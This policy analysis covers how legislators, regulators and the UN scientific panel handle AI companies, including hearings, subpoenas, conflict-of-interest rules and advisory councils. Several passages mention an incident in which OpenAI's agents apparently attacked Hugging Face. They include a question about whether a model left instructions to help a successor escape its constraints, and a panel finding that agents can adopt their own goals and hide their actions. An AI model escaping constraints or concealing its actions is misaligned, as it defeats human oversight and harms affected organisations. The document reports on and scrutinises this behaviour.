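Menin also pressed the witnesses on the chance of a catastrophe. Friend said the science was not yet rigorous enough to give precise probabilities for some catastrophic risks. Graham said Anthropic publishes reports on how likely it thinks certain threats are. Both answers can be true, since a company may be able to estimate particular threats but not the overall risk of disaster. Menin concluded that no company there could "quantify the risk of something cataclysmic happening" and called the answers "troubling at best". The witnesses were probably right about the science. Her complaint is stronger as a point about policy, because the companies were asking the public to accept a risk they could not measure.

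In the clearest concession of the day, Dwyer acknowledged that voluntary commitments and self-regulation are not enough to make AI safe, and said OpenAI supports specific regulation of frontier models. OpenAI had signed the voluntary White House accord six days earlier.

### Letters, subpoenas and hearings in Congress

In August 2026, a group of House Democrats wrote to OpenAI with 23 questions about the Hugging Face attack, including whether a model had left instructions to help its successor escape its constraints. They set a deadline of 24 August. The Democrats also wanted chief executives to testify under oath, but *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that they were in the minority and that only the Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, could make that happen. A letter from the minority is only a request, and a company that ignores it mainly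 risks bad publicity.

Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, was better placed because he chairs a subcommittee of the Senate Homeland Security Committee. Members of that subcommittee wrote to Altman about the attack in September, according to Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) describes separate demands from the two parties.

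Hawley held a hearing on 30 September titled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) names only one witness, Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that studies AI models in cooperation with the companies that make them. Painter said agents now work so fast and do so much that people often cannot supervise them in detail, and that companies use AI systems to watch other AI systems. He asked for more public information about capabilities, safeguards and incidents. Hawley argued that developers should pay for the harm their products do, as other manufacturers must. The hearing ended without agreement on next steps.

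Regulators can go further than sending letters. In October the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, sent OpenAI and Anthropic legally enforceable demands for information. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the agency sought documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards. Because such investigations are mostly confidential, the agency may learn more than a Senate committee would but disclose less to the public.

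The Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress on 3 January 2027, after the midterm elections, and gain the power to subpoena. The members who wrote the August letter will then belong to a majority that can order a company to answer. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) collects the investigations that members say they want.

### What followed Altman's testimony of May 2023

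Two of the senators at Hawley's hearing had questioned Altman more than three years earlier, on 16 May 2023, when he testified under oath to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. Richard Blumenthal chaired it, and Hawley was the senior Republican. Altman proposed safety standards, independent audits, and a new federal agency that would license the most capable models and could withdraw those licences. The mood was friendly, and when one senator asked whether Altman himself would be qualified to administer the rules, he replied that he loved his current job.

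That September, Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework centred on a licensing body, but Congress did not enact it. In May 2025, Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before the release of powerful models would be "disastrous". By autumn 2026, Blumenthal was dismissing the White House accord as unenforceable, arguing that companies could stop feeling "morally bound".

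It is hard to say how much effect the 2023 testimony had. It made licensing a respectable idea in Washington for a while, and it may have delayed other proposals by making the industry look cooperative. The transcript also lets anyone compare Altman's 2023 position with his 2025 one. He may have had good reasons for changing his mind, and a senator with both records can ask him why he did.

### Private sessions: candour against accountability

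Between September and December 2023, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and three colleagues held nine AI Insight Forums. The first brought Altman, Musk, Zuckerberg, Jensen Huang and other executives together with union and civil rights leaders. The organisers kept out the press and the public. Senators could attend, but at the first session they had to submit questions in writing instead of asking the guests directly.

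Schumer defended the closed doors by arguing that people speak more freely without cameras, and that senators who can't perform for an audience may listen. Elizabeth Warren objected that billionaires were lobbying senators in private with no questions asked, and Hawley refused to attend what he called a giant cocktail party for big tech. The forums led to a "roadmap" in May 2024, which called for at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on non-military AI research and left most regulation to the ordinary committees. Civil society groups complained that the roadmap did little about harms they had described in the sessions.

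Letting witnesses speak candidly is a good reason to close a session when they have information that would do damage if made public, such as the details of an unpatched security flaw. It is a weaker reason when executives are giving their opinions on policy. After the first forum, Schumer told reporters that everyone in the room had raised a hand when he asked whether government should have a role in regulating AI. Several had already said so in public. Closing the session mainly hid disagreements over what that role should be.

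A transcribed interview takes place in private, but congressional staff keep a full record and a false statement can still be a crime. Nvidia's Huang and his general counsel were due to give such interviews to the House on 1 and 2 December 2026, about how Nvidia's chips had reached China despite export controls. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, protested that its chairman had kept the committee out, although its regular intelligence briefings put it in a good position to ask the questions. The public has no right to a transcript of a meeting with a single senator, such as the one Altman and Huang were due to have with Mark Warner in July (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence’s top Democrat*).

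As another way to encourage candour, the Australian committee's final report recommends barring regulators from basing penalties on the information that companies must give certain authorities about possible unauthorised activity. Regulators could still investigate independently. Companies would have one less reason to delay, and the government would get the information sooner.

### What current and former employees add

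The New York council also heard from three former employees of the companies: Jacob Coxon of Anthropic, Daniel Kokotajlo of OpenAI and Alex Turner of Google DeepMind. Coxon said that loss of human control over AI was "more likely than not" on the current path and could end in extinction. Kokotajlo asked for more transparency and a slower pace. Turner warned that "misaligned" AI, which has aims its makers did not intend, could become a more dangerous adversary than China.

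An outside scientist could have made these forecasts. Insiders are most valuable for facts that outsiders lack, such as which tests a company skipped, what staff reported to managers, and which documents a committee should demand by name. They can also appear before the same members on the same day as the company and contradict its account. They may have grievances, or new careers that depend on their warnings, and someone who left a year ago may know little about the current model. Committees should therefore ask them for names, dates and documents as well as opinions.

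Contracts limit what current and former employees can say as witnesses. Confidentiality agreements cover trade secrets and internal data, and non-disparagement clauses forbid criticism of the company. OpenAI used to ask departing staff to sign a non-disparagement clause or risk losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, refused to sign. After the news site Vox exposed the practice in May 2024, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested equity and released most former staff from the clause. A subpoena helps witnesses speak despite these agreements, because courts are reluctant to let a private contract block testimony that the law compels.

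Statutory protections in the United States are patchy. A long-standing California law protects employees who testify to a public body about what they reasonably believe to be lawbreaking, but much of what worries AI researchers is legal. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, also protects staff who work on serious safety risks when they report a substantial danger, even if it involves no lawbreaking. It covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but does not mention city councils.

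US federal trade secret law protects a person who discloses a secret to an official in confidence and solely to report or investigate a suspected breach of the law. Reading the secret aloud at a televised hearing would not qualify. This is probably the best argument for private sessions, and it applies much more to employees than to chief executives, who can usually decide what their company discloses. Australian law is simpler for witnesses, because nobody can sue them over their evidence to a committee and punishing them for giving it is an offence.

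### The same executive in both roles

Altman has appeared in both roles, as a witness in the Senate in 2023 and as a briefer at the Security Council in 2026.

| | Briefer, Security Council, September 2026 | Witness, US Senate, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose him? | France proposed him and the Council agreed | The subcommittee invited him, with the Senate's subpoena power in the background |
| For whom did he speak? | OpenAI | OpenAI |
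| Did he have to answer? | No | Yes, under oath, in a hearing of about three hours |
| Did he have to disclose interests? | No | Not as a general condition, but a senator asked about his pay |
| Did he share in the decision? | No | No |

When the senator asked about his financial interests, Altman said that he had no equity in OpenAI. In December 2024 he told an interviewer that he had a very small holding through an old investment fund. The amount was minor by his account, but the public can compare the two statements only because the senator's question put his interests on the record, as a disclosure rule would have done.

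Legislators can also raise remarks that an executive made outside a hearing. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang appeared before the Senate Banking Committee for more than three hours on 3 December 2026. According to WSOC-TV's *Takeaways from a combative Senate hearing for Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, Senator Pete Ricketts reminded Huang that he had personally assured members of the committee that chip smuggling was not a problem, and then said he no longer believed a word Huang said.

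## Company scientists on the UN scientific panel and the meaning of independence

A briefer or witness from a company speaks for the company, but a Google scientist who sits on the UN scientific panel officially speaks only for herself. This arrangement lets the panel draw on people who build AI, but it depends heavily on how the UN chooses them and what they promise.

### The rules in resolution 79/325

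The UN General Assembly set up the panel by consensus, without a vote. The founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), provides for 40 members who serve for three years in their personal capacity.

The Secretary-General first publishes an open call with criteria. He then recommends 40 people, weighing their expertise, disciplines, regions and gender and giving "due consideration" to governments' nominees. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and none may work for the UN. The Assembly then appoints them. Because the list has only 40 names for 40 seats, the Assembly can accept or refuse it but cannot choose among candidates.

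Candidates must disclose every conflict of interest when they are nominated, and members must keep doing so after their appointment. Under the resolution, conflicts include financial, professional and personal interests that may affect a person's impartiality. The resolution doesn't specify who reads the declarations, whether the public may see them, or what a member with a conflict must do. It is stricter about donors, whose contributions to the panel must be public.

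The panel produces one summary report a year, plus shorter thematic briefs when it sees a need. These bring together existing research and must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel can describe what a policy would probably do but should not tell governments to adopt it. Military AI is outside its mandate, so the panel cannot, for example, study the Pentagon's contracts with AI companies. The Assembly can reconsider all these terms at the session that opens in September 2027.

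### The vote of February 2026

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries answered the open call in the autumn of 2025, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies reviewed them. António Guterres published his list of candidates on 4 February 2026. A report that day by the Slovak news agency SITA, *Maria Ressaová a Yoshua Bengio boli nominovaní do panelu OSN*, already named the candidates from Google DeepMind and Microsoft, so governments knew they were voting for company employees.

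The Assembly approved the list on 12 February by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members did not vote. China, Russia and America's allies in Europe and Asia all voted in favour.

The United States had asked for the recorded vote. Its delegate, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the Associated Press's *UN approves science panel on AI impact*. She said AI governance was not a matter for the UN to dictate, and that Washington would not cede authority to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. She also objected to the "nontransparent way" the UN had picked the members.

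The complaint about dictating is weak, because the panel can't dictate anything. The complaint about selection is better founded, because the FAQ lists the criteria but doesn't explain how the reviewers narrowed 2,600 candidates to 40. None of Lovelace's reported objections concerned the influence of companies.

Ukraine did object to one member, Andrei Neznamov, whom Russia had nominated. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* describes this as a concern about a potential conflict of interest. Neznamov is a managing director at Sberbank, Russia's largest bank. Sberbank builds its own AI models and is majority state-owned, so his employer is both a company and an arm of the state.

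### What the cap of two limits

Four members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI have their main job at an American technology company, according to the panel's *Panel Members* page.

| Member | Employer | Listed under | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girmaw Abebe Tadesse | Microsoft | Ethiopia | Leads the company's AI for Good Lab in Kenya |
| Joëlle Barral | Google DeepMind | France | Leads AI research and healthcare innovation, from Paris |
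| Maximilian Nickel | Meta | Germany | Leads research on the alignment and democratic governance of frontier AI |
| Silvio Savarese | Salesforce | Italy | Chief scientist, and a professor at Stanford |

The panel can have at most two members of the same nationality and two from the same employer, regardless of where the employer is based. Each of the four companies has one member, and none of these members fills an American place. The two American places went to academics, Vipin Kumar of the University of Minnesota and Martha Palmer of the University of Colorado.

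Universities benefit from the same gap. Princeton has two members, listed under Senegal and Latvia. Carnegie Mellon has one, listed under Iran, and Washington University in St. Louis has one, listed under Saint Kitts and Nevis. Altogether, ten of the 40 members are American or work mainly for an American university or company. An eleventh, co-chair Maria Ressa, is a Philippine journalist who is also a professor at Columbia.

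The cap doesn't limit industry's total share either. At least four more members hold company posts: Neznamov; Román Orús, a co-founder of the Spanish firm Multiverse Computing; Tuka Alhanai, a founding partner at an AI services firm; and Awa Bousso Dramé, the chief executive of CoastGIS. That brings the total to at least eight, or a fifth of the panel. Others have founded companies, including Wang Jian, who founded Alibaba Cloud and now directs a research laboratory. The resolution doesn't define "industry", so the count depends on the definition used.

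In theory, 20 companies could fill the whole panel with two employees each. All 20 could be American, as long as enough of the employees held different nationalities. The requirements for a range of regions and disciplines make such a panel very unlikely, but they set no quotas and leave the balance to the Secretary-General's judgment.

Panel rules can directly limit industry participation. A European Union (2025) regulation calls for experts on the scientific panel that helps enforce the EU's AI Act to be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. Barral and Nickel would plainly not meet that standard, and Tadesse and Savarese very probably would not either.

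### What "personal capacity" means

Members of the panel are UN "experts on mission", a legal status for people who work for the UN without joining its staff. Each has promised not to seek or accept instructions about the work from any government or other source. If Google told Barral to get a paragraph softened, it would be asking her to break that promise.

The status also offers some protection. Under a 1946 convention, experts on mission are immune from legal process for what they say or write as part of the mission, and only the Secretary-General can waive that immunity. A company therefore could not easily sue an employee over a passage in the panel's report, but it could still deny her a promotion without giving the real reason.

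A member's promise not to take instructions doesn't change the member's interests. An employee who owns shares in the company and hopes to stay there can see its point of view without being told to. When it released its first report in July, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) described its members in a press release as "independent of any government, company or institution". That is true of a research director at Meta only if "independent" means that nobody gives him orders. The report's disclaimer is more careful, describing the members as serving in their personal capacities and not as representatives of any organisation.

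Independence also has to mean more than freedom from company influence. States, funders and the panel's own secretariat could each influence its work, and safeguards against one may not protect against the others.

### Independence from companies

Tony Oweke, who took part in the UN negotiations on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments readily agreed on this part of independence. He doubts that the panel can achieve it with four members from big American technology firms, some of which have been accused of suppressing their own employees' unfavourable research.

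The panel's preliminary report gives some evidence on the other side. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) warned that the concentration of AI in a few firms and countries could undermine democratic accountability, and found that the institutions needed to assess AI independently were still "embryonic". Large developers would not have chosen to publicise either point, so the company scientists evidently did not keep out all unwelcome findings. But a reader can't tell what earlier drafts contained or who objected to what. The disclaimer describes the report as a "broad consensus" that no member need endorse in full.

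Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden, argued in their critique *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that a panel of 40 experts should make its disagreements visible. They noted that the panel had published no declarations of its members' interests, and they questioned its reliance on developers' own evidence. They added that none of this proves capture and that they did not doubt the members' integrity.

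The thematic brief of 21 September, on the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, was a harder test of independence because the panel was assessing a named company. OpenAI has no employee on the panel, but Tadesse works for Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, and Barral and Nickel work for OpenAI's competitors. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), doesn't mention whether any of the three stood aside.

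The panel found that "basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked". It was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and hide what they do. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) objected in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that this treats a company's misconduct as a problem with the model. They thought the brief gave too much attention to technical remedies and too little to legal liability.

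If the critics are right, the framing suits OpenAI and every other developer, but that wouldn't show that company members influenced it. Bengio, the other co-chair, had warned about loss of control for years before he joined the panel. The panel also traced the agents' behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices" about training, testing and deployment, wording that the critics themselves quote and that a developer would be unlikely to suggest.

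Professors can have conflicts of interest too. Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed, OpenAI and Anthropic. Some such ties are on the public record. Bengio is co-president of the nonprofit LawZero, whose first donors included Jaan Tallinn and Open Philanthropy. Tallinn led an early funding round for Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI a $30 million grant in 2017.

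It isn't clear which way such ties would bias an academic. These donors are best known for funding work on the dangers of AI, so an academic who depended on them might be more tempted to stress those dangers than to spare the companies. An acknowledged conflict doesn't show that anyone skewed a finding, but it gives readers a reason to want the details, for academics as much as for company scientists.

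### Independence from states

The negotiators disagreed most about how much influence governments should have over the panel. Oweke recalls that developing countries wanted states to have a light role in guiding the panel's administration and a larger part in nominating its members. Northern governments opposed any channel for government influence. The resolution is closer to the northern position, since no assembly of states approves the panel's text and the panel chooses the subjects of its briefs.

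Tucker and colleagues asked in July whether states could filter what the panel publishes. According to both its FAQ and its September press release, the panel's findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". This largely settles the formal question, but states can still affect the work in several ways. They appoint the members and can end or rewrite the mandate in 2027. They also set the deadline for the panel's reports, which it has to present at the UN's annual Global Dialogue. For the preliminary report, this left the panel just under four months between its first meeting on 3 March 2026 and publication on 1 July.

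Some members work for governments or advise them. Yutaka Matsuo chairs a committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office. Qinghua Lu is a research director at CSIRO, Australia's national research agency. Neznamov chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics. They have made the same promise as the company scientists, and it has the same limits. A researcher at a state laboratory may be as reluctant to embarrass the government as a Meta researcher is to embarrass Meta.

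### Funders and the secretariat

The resolution gives the panel no new budget. UN support has to come from "existing resources", and the panel depends on donors for the rest. The preliminary report acknowledges that the panel could not have done its work without support from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, part of the philanthropy of eBay's founder.

Tucker and colleagues point out that the acknowledgement omits the amounts, the split between money and help in kind, and any conditions. The amounts matter because a panel can risk offending a donor who pays a twentieth of its costs, but perhaps not one who pays half. Publishing only the names barely meets the resolution's demand for "full transparency". The critics suggest pooling contributions so that nobody can match a government's money to a particular piece of work. At the end of their article, they disclose their own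 funders and note that a co-author, Virginia Dignum, sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel.

A frontier developer could also become a donor, because the resolution encourages the private sector to contribute. None was on the list in July.

According to Oweke, the secretariat is where practice differs most from what governments wanted. Because UN agencies compete for mandates and shrinking donations, member states wanted the UN to provide only administrative and logistical help. They were unwilling to give the job to the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and preferred to draw on a group of agencies. But that office now coordinates the secretariat, whose staff include people from ITU and UNESCO. It also raises the panel's funds and runs its communications, and it helped review the candidates.

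The UN has taken some steps to protect the panel's independence. Three people from the United Nations University help draft and edit, and they answer to the panel on substance. The secretariat doesn't direct the scientific work, according to the FAQ, although it gives "substantive support" on request.

McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, argues that the panel's assumptions nonetheless follow the UN's usual line that poorer countries need to adopt AI quickly to develop. This suggests influence but is not strong evidence of it, because the panel may have reached that view from the research, and many of its members from developing countries may have held it before they joined.

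### Missing rules of procedure

Written procedures would resolve many of these doubts. According to Oweke, governments could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague resolution, which left the co-chairs and vice-chairs to write the rules they would then administer. The United Nations' *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* records Guterres telling the members at their first meeting that they would establish their working methods within "a few months".

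No adopted rules seem to have been made public since. The UN has restated that the secretariat does not steer the science and, according to Ahmed, has acknowledged "conflicts" of some kind. Neither statement covers how the panel handles a member with an interest in the subject or what happens when members disagree. In their October article, Tucker and colleagues still counted the panel's "structural opacity" among their four main objections.

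The EU's panel has to be more explicit, because *Article 8 Rules of procedure* (European Union, 2025) requires members to adopt, by simple majority, rules that cover voting.

Tucker and colleagues compare how other scientific bodies handle declarations of interest. The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' forms in a searchable public database. The World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and reports. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) keeps its forms confidential but has a standing committee review them. The critics want the UN panel to have public declarations, a committee, and rules on when a member must stand aside. The committee is probably more important than the public declarations, because publishing a conflict does little good if the member can still draft the passage it concerns.

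### How other scientific panels divide the work

The UN panel has very different relations with governments from the IPCC, although the UN often presents it as an IPCC for AI. A plenary of member states decides the IPCC's procedures. Governments help set its questions, review its drafts and approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Scientists write the assessments and can refuse wording that contradicts the evidence. IPBES, the equivalent body for biodiversity, works in much the same way.

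Line-by-line approval gives governments power over the summary, which is the part most people will read. In Berlin in 2014, they removed figures on the emissions of richer and poorer groups of countries from the summary on cutting emissions, although the material remained elsewhere in the report. But a government that has approved each sentence can't easily disown the result. The UN's AI panel doesn't have that kind of commitment from any government, least of all the United States, which voted against the panel's appointment.

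The IPCC's procedure is also slow. Its assessment cycles take six to seven years, and those of IPBES take about three. An AI report begun six years ago would have been planned before ChatGPT existed. The UN panel published its brief on the Hugging Face attack about ten weeks after the event, which no plenary of governments could have done. Oweke notes that this speed means thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports.

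Making the AI panel more accountable to states through a government plenary could make it less independent of companies. Oil-producing states have defended their main industry in climate negotiations, and oil company employees have served as IPCC authors. If the plenary had to approve the panel's reports line by line, the American and Chinese governments could object to any sentence that threatened their leading developers.

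The International AI Safety Report, by contrast, involves company scientists as outside reviewers. The January 2025 edition credits reviewers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, among others. About 30 countries backed the project after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, and Bengio chairs it too. Governments nominate an advisory panel that comments on drafts, but the chair and the writers decide what goes in.

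Company reviewers can point out an outdated figure or an incorrect description of training, and the writers can accept the correction without taking the company's advice on anything else. This arrangement works best when outsiders can see the comments. The IPCC publishes its review comments with the authors' responses, and the same practice would show which passages a developer had tried to change.

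### Should company scientists have seats?

The main argument for seating company scientists is that they know things academics don't. Much of the important work on advanced AI now happens inside companies, and someone who has worked on large training runs can tell when a published claim is implausible. But employees remain bound by confidentiality, so they mostly contribute experience and judgement. Barral's seat on the panel doesn't allow her to share Google's unpublished test results with it.

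The argument also applies to some of these four people more than others. Going by the panel's short biographies, only Nickel works mainly on the governance and alignment of frontier models. Tadesse's laboratory applies AI to social problems, and Barral is an expert in imaging and robotics. Their knowledge is useful to a panel that also covers health and agriculture, but it does less to close the gap between governments and frontier developers. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has anyone on the panel.

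A ban on company employees would leave many other industry ties in place. Oweke points out that industry pays for much AI research, so a panel of professors would still include people with company grants, consultancies or former students at the big laboratories. Companies also want different things. *Engaged, But Not Married Yet*, a paper from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, rejects the idea of a unified private sector as one of the false premises of AI governance. A scientist from Meta has good reason to challenge a claim that benefits Google, but less reason to challenge one that benefits both companies, such as the view that liability rules would be premature.

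The case against giving company scientists seats is that their loyalties may be divided, which can damage the panel even if every member behaves perfectly. The InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest*, written for panels convened by the world's science academies, warns that allegations of conflict or bias can undermine a report however competent its authors are. The UN's panel is especially vulnerable because it can't compel anyone to act and depends on being believed. A government that dislikes a finding can dismiss it by pointing to the four employers instead of addressing the evidence.

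The panel could also get much of the same knowledge without giving companies seats, since the resolution allows it to consult outside experts informally. After the September brief, Guterres encouraged experts "from frontier AI labs" to engage with it, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. A company scientist who reviews a chapter can correct its mistakes but can't vote on its conclusions or bargain with the authors over changes.

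Informal consultation, however, has fewer safeguards than membership. A member from Google has to declare her interests, has promised to take no instructions, and appears by name in the report. The resolution requires none of this from experts consulted informally. If the panel consulted company scientists instead of giving them seats, and did not publish their names and comments, industry could have as much influence as before and the public would know less about it.

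## Technology executives as appointed government advisers

Government-appointed advisers can have more influence than people who only brief officials or testify, because they help write their committee's recommendations and may get information the public lacks. Members of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, for example, can ask the heads of federal agencies for scientific and technical information, according to PC Gamer. Most of them also keep their jobs in business. US law tries to manage the resulting conflicts of interest with separate rules for the committee and its individual members.

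### The Federal Advisory Committee Act

Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act in 1972, partly because it worried that industries were using advisory committees to lobby officials in private. The Act covers any committee, task force or similar group that the president or an agency sets up or uses to obtain advice. Its main requirements are:

- Balance. The members must be "fairly balanced" in their points of view and in relation to the committee's functions. Neither the appointing official nor any special interest may inappropriately influence the advice. The Act sets no quotas, and judges have disagreed about whether courts can enforce this requirement at all.
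- Open meetings. The committee normally has to announce each meeting at least 15 days ahead and let the public attend and submit statements. Officials can close a meeting for certain reasons, such as to protect classified information or trade secrets.
- Public records. Anyone can see the committee's minutes, working papers and reports, subject to the exemptions in freedom of information law.
- Federal supervision. A government official attends every meeting and can end it. The committee needs a written charter and expires after two years unless the government renews it.

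The president's science council followed these rules in April 2024, when it discussed a report on AI in research for nearly an hour in public and then approved it unanimously. FedScoop's *Scientists must be empowered — not replaced — by AI* quotes Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer and one of the members who spoke. The public could hear what a Microsoft executive wanted the government to do. But the Act lets subcommittees prepare drafts in private, so the public may see little of how the members reached agreement.

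The Act doesn't apply to a group whose members are all full-time or permanent part-time federal officials. This exemption is sensible, since officials could hardly govern if they had to announce every meeting among themselves two weeks ahead. But it also gives a White House that wants privacy a reason to keep outsiders off the formal membership list.

A government task force can include people from outside government if it follows the Federal Advisory Committee Act. In 2021 the White House set up a task force to plan shared computing and data for AI researchers, with members from government, universities and companies. It operated as a federal advisory committee, according to OODA Loop's *White House Forms Team to Develop Blueprint for National AI Infrastructure* (2021).

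### Ethics rules for temporary government employees

Outside advisers often become "special government employees", people the government expects to work no more than 130 days in a year, with or without pay. Members of the science council have traditionally had this status. The main federal conflict-of-interest law makes it a crime for special government employees to take part personally and substantially in a "particular matter" that would affect their own financial interests or those of their employer.

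The law's effect on a chief executive depends heavily on what counts as a particular matter. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, is on the science council. He would break the law if he advised on whether to grant Nvidia an export licence without a waiver. He could probably advise on whether AI is good for the economy, because that subject is too broad to count as a particular matter. A proposed rule for makers of advanced chips falls between these two cases. Federal regulations let committee members work on a rule if it affects their employer only as part of a wider class, but this exception doesn't cover shares they own in the employer. Huang owns a large stake in Nvidia, so he would need a waiver to advise on such a rule.

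The official who appoints an adviser can grant a conflict-of-interest waiver by certifying that the need for the person's services outweighs the potential conflict. Most special government employees file their financial disclosures confidentially, so officials can check for conflicts but the public generally can't. Some committee members are exempt from these rules because the government appoints them as "representatives", who are expected to speak for an industry or another outside group.

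### The president's science council

Trump re-established the science council in January 2025 through Executive Order 14177 but did not appoint its first 13 members until March 2026. The council can have up to 24 members, and the White House said it would name more. Its co-chairs are David Sacks, a venture capitalist, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. The table takes members and their main posts from FedScoop's *Trump taps Mark Zuckerberg, Larry Ellison for science, tech advisory panel* and additional affiliations from *Trump Names Tech Industry Leaders to PCAST* (Edwards, 2026).

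| Member | Main company or post | Leads or invests in AI, chip or cloud companies? |
|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen | Andreessen Horowitz | Yes, as an investor |
| Sergey Brin | Google | Yes |
| Safra Catz | Oracle | Yes |
| Michael Dell | Dell Technologies | Yes, it makes servers for AI data centres |
| Jacob DeWitte | Oklo | No, but it plans to sell nuclear power to data centres |
| Fred Ehrsam | Coinbase and Paradigm | Partly, because Paradigm mainly invests in crypto but also in AI |
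| Larry Ellison | Oracle | Yes |
| David Friedberg | The Production Board | Not mainly; his firm focuses on food and life sciences |
| Jensen Huang | Nvidia | Yes |
| John Martinis | University of California, Santa Barbara | No, though he has worked on quantum chips at Google and a start-up |
| Bob Mumgaard | Commonwealth Fusion Systems | No, but Google and Nvidia have invested in it |
| Lisa Su | AMD | Yes |
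| Mark Zuckerberg | Meta | Yes |

Eight of the 13 advisers clearly lead or invest in AI, chip or cloud companies, or nine if Ehrsam is counted. DeWitte and Mumgaard would also profit from the growth of data centres, which need a great deal of electricity. Martinis, a Nobel laureate in physics, is the only academic.

Only two of the leading American frontier developers, Google and Meta, have one of their own people on Trump's technology advisory council. Goldman (2026) notes in *Trump taps Zuckerberg, Huang, Ellison for tech advisory council* that Trump left out Sam Altman and Elon Musk. Nobody from Anthropic is on the council either. The industry is heavily represented, but some of the companies whose models raise the hardest safety questions are represented only by competitors, suppliers and investors.

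Jennifer Jones of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, said that nearly every member had a direct financial stake in the policies the council would advise on. R&D World's *A science council without scientists* reports her objection and adds that Google, Meta and Nvidia each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration. It also compares the council with President Biden's, where 20 of 30 members belonged to the national academies of sciences, engineering and medicine.

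The donations don't show that anyone bought a seat, because Su also served on Biden's council and presidents have included business leaders among their science advisers for decades. The council's lack of variety is a more serious problem. The executive order calls for members with "diverse perspectives and expertise", according to AERA's *President Trump Announces Appointments to Science and Technology Advisory Council* (2026), but the first 13 appointees include no trade unionist, consumer advocate or specialist in AI safety.

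The administration could answer that the Act measures balance against a committee's functions. *President Donald J. Trump Launches PCAST to Restore American Leadership* (White House, 2025) describes the council's purpose as advancing American innovation and competitiveness, and choosing successful founders is easier to defend for that purpose. The choice became much harder to defend in October 2026, when the Super Intelligence Force asked the council to assess the risks of AI.

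### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the force on 4 October 2026. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. His three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's human resources agency. The other members include Vice President JD Vance, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, which relies on a Wall Street Journal report. The force reports to Trump and Wiles.

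The charter gives the force 120 days to report. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that this period began after Trump's announcement, on 15 October, when the force formally adopted the charter at its first official meeting. The deadline is therefore 12 February 2027, though the charter also allows for an extension or for the transfer of the force's functions to an agency.

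According to Hindustan Times, the report has to cover cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models, the possible harm from excessive regulation, and risks to sectors such as finance, energy, transport and agriculture. The charter also proposes studying whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches.

At its first meeting, the force commissioned the science council to study three areas of risk:

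1. cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure;
2. biosecurity and other uses of AI that can serve both civilian and harmful purposes;
3. "model control and accountability".

The third area, accountability, concerns the companies' own conduct most directly. A serious study of it would have to cover what developers should owe people harmed by their models. Zuckerberg and Brin have an obvious interest in the answer. So does Huang, because stricter rules could slow the growth of companies that buy Nvidia's chips.

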